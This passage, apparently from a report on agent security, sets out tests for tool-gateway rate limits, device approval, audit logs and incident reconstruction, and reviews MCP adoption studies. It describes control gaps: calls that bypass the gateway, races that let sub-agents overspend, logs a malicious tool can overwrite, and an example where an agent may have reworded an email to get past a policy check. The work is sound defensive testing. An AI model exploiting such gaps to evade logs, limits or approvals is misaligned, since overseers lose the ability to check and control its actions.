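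Numbering the entries is a simpler way to find lost entries, since a missing number reveals one. But an action that bypasses the gateway never gets a number. In another simulation, where 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, the range estimated from the numbers almost never included the true total.

### Making a rate limit fail

The tests below are for a sliding window that allows each credential 30 calls a minute.

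| Property | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous calls share one count | Send 60 calls at once through two copies of the gateway | Exactly 30 reach the service |
| The limit holds across a window boundary | Send 30 calls just before the minute changes and 30 just after | No 60-second period contains more than 30 accepted calls |
| A restart does not clear the count | Make 30 calls, restart the gateway and try again at once | The gateway refuses the new call |
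| A caller cannot multiply its allowance | Use one credential under ten agent names, from ten addresses and in ten sessions | The total stays at 30 a minute |
| Losing the counter does not remove the limit | Disconnect the counter's storage, then try to read and to delete a record | The gateway refuses the deletion and holds reads to a small temporary limit |

For a token bucket, the maximum in the first two tests is b + rT, the bucket's capacity plus its refill over the period. The tester should count calls at the target service, because a gateway might return an error for a call it has already forwarded.

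The first test needs many repetitions because a race between two calls depends on their timing. Sub-agents overspent Khan's unprotected budget in all 30 runs, but few races are so obvious. If a race occurs in 5% of attempts, 30 attempts would miss it about one time in five. As with missing log entries, it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

These tests should run on a copy of the system. A burst of calls can slow a live service for its other users, and if another company runs the service, the burst would look like an attack.

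### Trying every route to approval

Device approval has more routes than the other two controls, so it needs more tests. Five cases cover the main ways it can fail.

| Case | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved device | Connect a new device that knows the shared password | The device cannot run even a harmless command |
| Expired request | Approve a request after its time limit | The gateway rejects the approval |
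| Wider scopes | Have a read-only device ask for administrator rights, and have an approver without those rights say yes | The device stays read-only |
| Changed key | Present an approved device's name with a different key | The gateway treats it as a new device |
| Revoked credential | Remove a device while it is connected, then use its old token | Its next command and its next connection both fail |

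The tester repeats these cases for remote devices, programs on the gateway's own computer, web pages, connections forwarded over SSH, setup codes and chat commands. That makes up to 30 tests, though a few combinations make no sense.

Some routes, such as OpenClaw's default route for local programs, will fail the first test by design. The tester should record each one as an exception and name the person who accepted it. If the tester leaves a route out, the next administrator may assume it requires approval.

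Checking the list of approved devices and trying a harmless command is safer than relying on an error message, because a gateway could display a refusal after it has already saved the new device.

### What Microsoft's conformance tests leave out

Microsoft's draft gateway specification lists 22 requirements a product must meet to conform and 13 areas that tests must cover, including the audit trail, the rate limiter, sessions and behaviour after an error.

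In its worked example, the rate limiter allows three calls in 300 seconds and should refuse the fourth. The calls arrive one at a time, so a limiter that miscounts simultaneous calls would pass. Another clause requires the limiter to handle simultaneous calls safely, but the list of limiter tests includes only using calls, running out, resetting and expiry. It omits restarts and callers with several identities. A separate test area covers a failed limiter.

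Twelve of the 22 requirements only specify a default setting or the number of values in a list, such as exactly three approval states. A program can check these in seconds, and they help products work together, but meeting them is little evidence that the gateway stops dangerous calls. The most important requirement is that the gateway intercepts all tool calls. Sending calls through the gateway can't test this, because the requirement fails when a call bypasses the gateway.

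Under the specification's section on errors, every component is supposed to refuse when something goes wrong. But if the gateway cannot reach the database of known software flaws, it is supposed to log the error and return an empty list. A conforming product can therefore report no known flaws because it was unable to look them up.

A test with 200 actions would also miss a storage limit. One type of server in the specification keeps a call history that holds 1,000 entries by default, then discards the oldest. Unless the operator copies the entries elsewhere, a busy agent could cause the record of a deletion to be discarded within an hour, so a log test should run past any such limit. The specification covers the creation, expiry and revocation of agents' sessions but has no rules for pairing devices, so a conforming gateway may have no device approval at all.

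### Keeping a repaired flaw repaired

A regression test repeats the steps that exposed a flaw, and developers run it on every later version of the program. They should first run it on the faulty version to confirm that it fails. If it passes there, it does not detect the flaw, so a pass on the repaired version is not evidence that the flaw is fixed.

The test should also cover routes similar to the original one. If a website connected under a false label, testers should try every label, with and without a proxy in between. This might have caught the proxy bypass in OpenClaw before its release. To test a log like Copilot's, they should ask for the same document in a dozen different ways.

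An operator also needs regression tests, because the developers test their own settings, not the operator's. An update can change a default, and a new tool can open an unlogged route. A company like Nair's could run all the tests automatically after every update and whenever somebody connects a new tool.

### Reconstructing an incident from the log alone

A log can pass a completeness test and still leave an investigator unable to explain an accident. A practice exercise can reveal this beforehand:

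1. One team stages an incident on a test system and writes down what happened.
2. A second team receives the log and the company's rules, but has no access to the agent or to the people involved.
3. The second team answers a fixed set of questions.
4. The first team compares the answers with its notes.

Nian and colleagues suggest asking what happened, whether it complied with the rules, and who or what was responsible. In one of their examples, an agent looks up customer records and sends an email. The log records both steps but not that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded version. An investigator with this log can't tell whether the email was ordinary or an attempt to get around the check.

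Investigators need to be able to answer "undecidable" to the second question. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many entries there are. Suppose a rule at Nair's company says that an agent may delete data only in the environment that the requesting agent named. If the entries have no field for that environment, investigators can't tell from the log whether the deletion complied.

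Each undecidable answer shows developers a field they should add, which is more useful to them than an overall score. Confident wrong answers should be counted separately because they could lead a company to blame the wrong employee. Some exercises should involve no violation, or the investigators will learn to expect one.

An exercise is also worth repeating with one of the logs missing. Nian and colleagues describe an experimental fallback that hides statistical signals in the wording of each agent's output, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part. With the agents' names removed, its attributions were still 21 to 24% correct, compared with at most 4% for the other methods. That is far too low for it to replace a log. The paper's evidence comes from code scans, a gateway trial and this kind of recovery, so it doesn't show how well people would do in such an exercise.

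### How many systems have the controls

There is little evidence on adoption, and most of it concerns MCP. Two studies from 2026 are based on published code. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined applications that use MCP servers, and Zhang and colleagues, whose work on inflated bills appeared earlier, examined the servers' own code. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) and Padilla's survey in *Exposed by Design* (2026) are based on contacting servers over the internet.

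| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majeed and colleagues | 1,723 open-source applications | An AI model classified the code, and people checked samples | 90.8% write logs; 37.2% ask a person before a tool call |
| Zhang and colleagues | 95 random public code repositories for MCP servers and connections | Software searched all the code, and two authors reviewed each match | 7 have a rate limit; 1 has a spending cap |
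| *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* | 7,973 live servers | Automatic connection attempts | 40.55% require no authentication |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Active security tests | 91.8% lack OAuth |

None of these figures comes from a vendor's poll of its customers, which would measure what companies believe they have.

#### Logs and approvals

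The 90.8% figure is weak evidence about audit logs, because an application counted as logging if it wrote ordinary status messages about any part of its work with a server, such as connecting to it or handling an error. It did not have to record every tool call, name the user or protect the log file. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) observes that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. None of the four studies compared a log with an independent record, so none measured how complete the logs are.

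The approval figure is more informative because an application counted only if its code blocked a tool call until a person answered. In the other 62.8% of applications, the model's request is enough to run any enabled tool. A fifth of the applications had neither an approval step nor a list of permitted tools. The approval prompts cover single actions and do not involve approving a phone.

The classification seems reliable. When Majeed and colleagues checked 30 applications by hand, they agreed with 96.5% of the model's labels. But the sample contains only public GitHub projects with at least ten stars, so it does not represent commercial products or companies' internal applications.

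#### Rate limits

Seven of 95 repositories is about 7%, and with a sample of this size the true share could plausibly be between 4 and 14%. That is low for a control that MCP requires servers to have. Some operators may set limits at a gateway or in their hosting settings, where a search of the server's code would not find them.

This study is also a warning about cheaper surveys. Zhang and colleagues had first scanned 3,830 repositories but had collected a median of only one code file from each. For the 95 that they later searched in full, the first scan had missed 16 of the 17 repositories with any kind of safeguard. Keywords could mislead in the other direction too. The full search turned up 35 new matches for terms such as "throttle", and only six were real rate limits. (The first scan had already found the seventh.)

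Testing live servers could settle whether rate limits work. Padilla ran the largest active test among these studies but left out all tests that flood a server with calls, because they might have disrupted the server. The study therefore has no result on rate limits.

#### Access and device approval

The two live surveys appear to disagree. About 70% of servers in the larger survey lacked OAuth, compared with 91.8% in Padilla's. But the larger survey had a higher share of servers that required no credential at all, 40.55% compared with 23% (106 of 464) in Padilla's biggest scan. The surveys found their servers in different ways, and the population changes fast. Three days after Padilla's biggest scan, 41.6% of its servers had disappeared. Both surveys support the conclusion that a large minority of the servers they reached were open to anyone.

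Many servers without OAuth use a fixed token or key instead, so a server that lacks OAuth is not necessarily open. None of the four studies measured whether a person has to approve a new device, which is a separate control from a login.

#### Documented features

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) gathers information on 30 widely used agents, including their autonomy, user controls and safety. A buyer can use it to see which features a developer has documented, but it did not test those features. A buyer who saw only an entry for "activity log" would not learn about the gaps that Anthropic documents in its own transcripts.

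Researchers have also paid less attention to these questions than to attacks. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 11 present attacks, 12 present defences, three are audits and two deal with running agents in practice.
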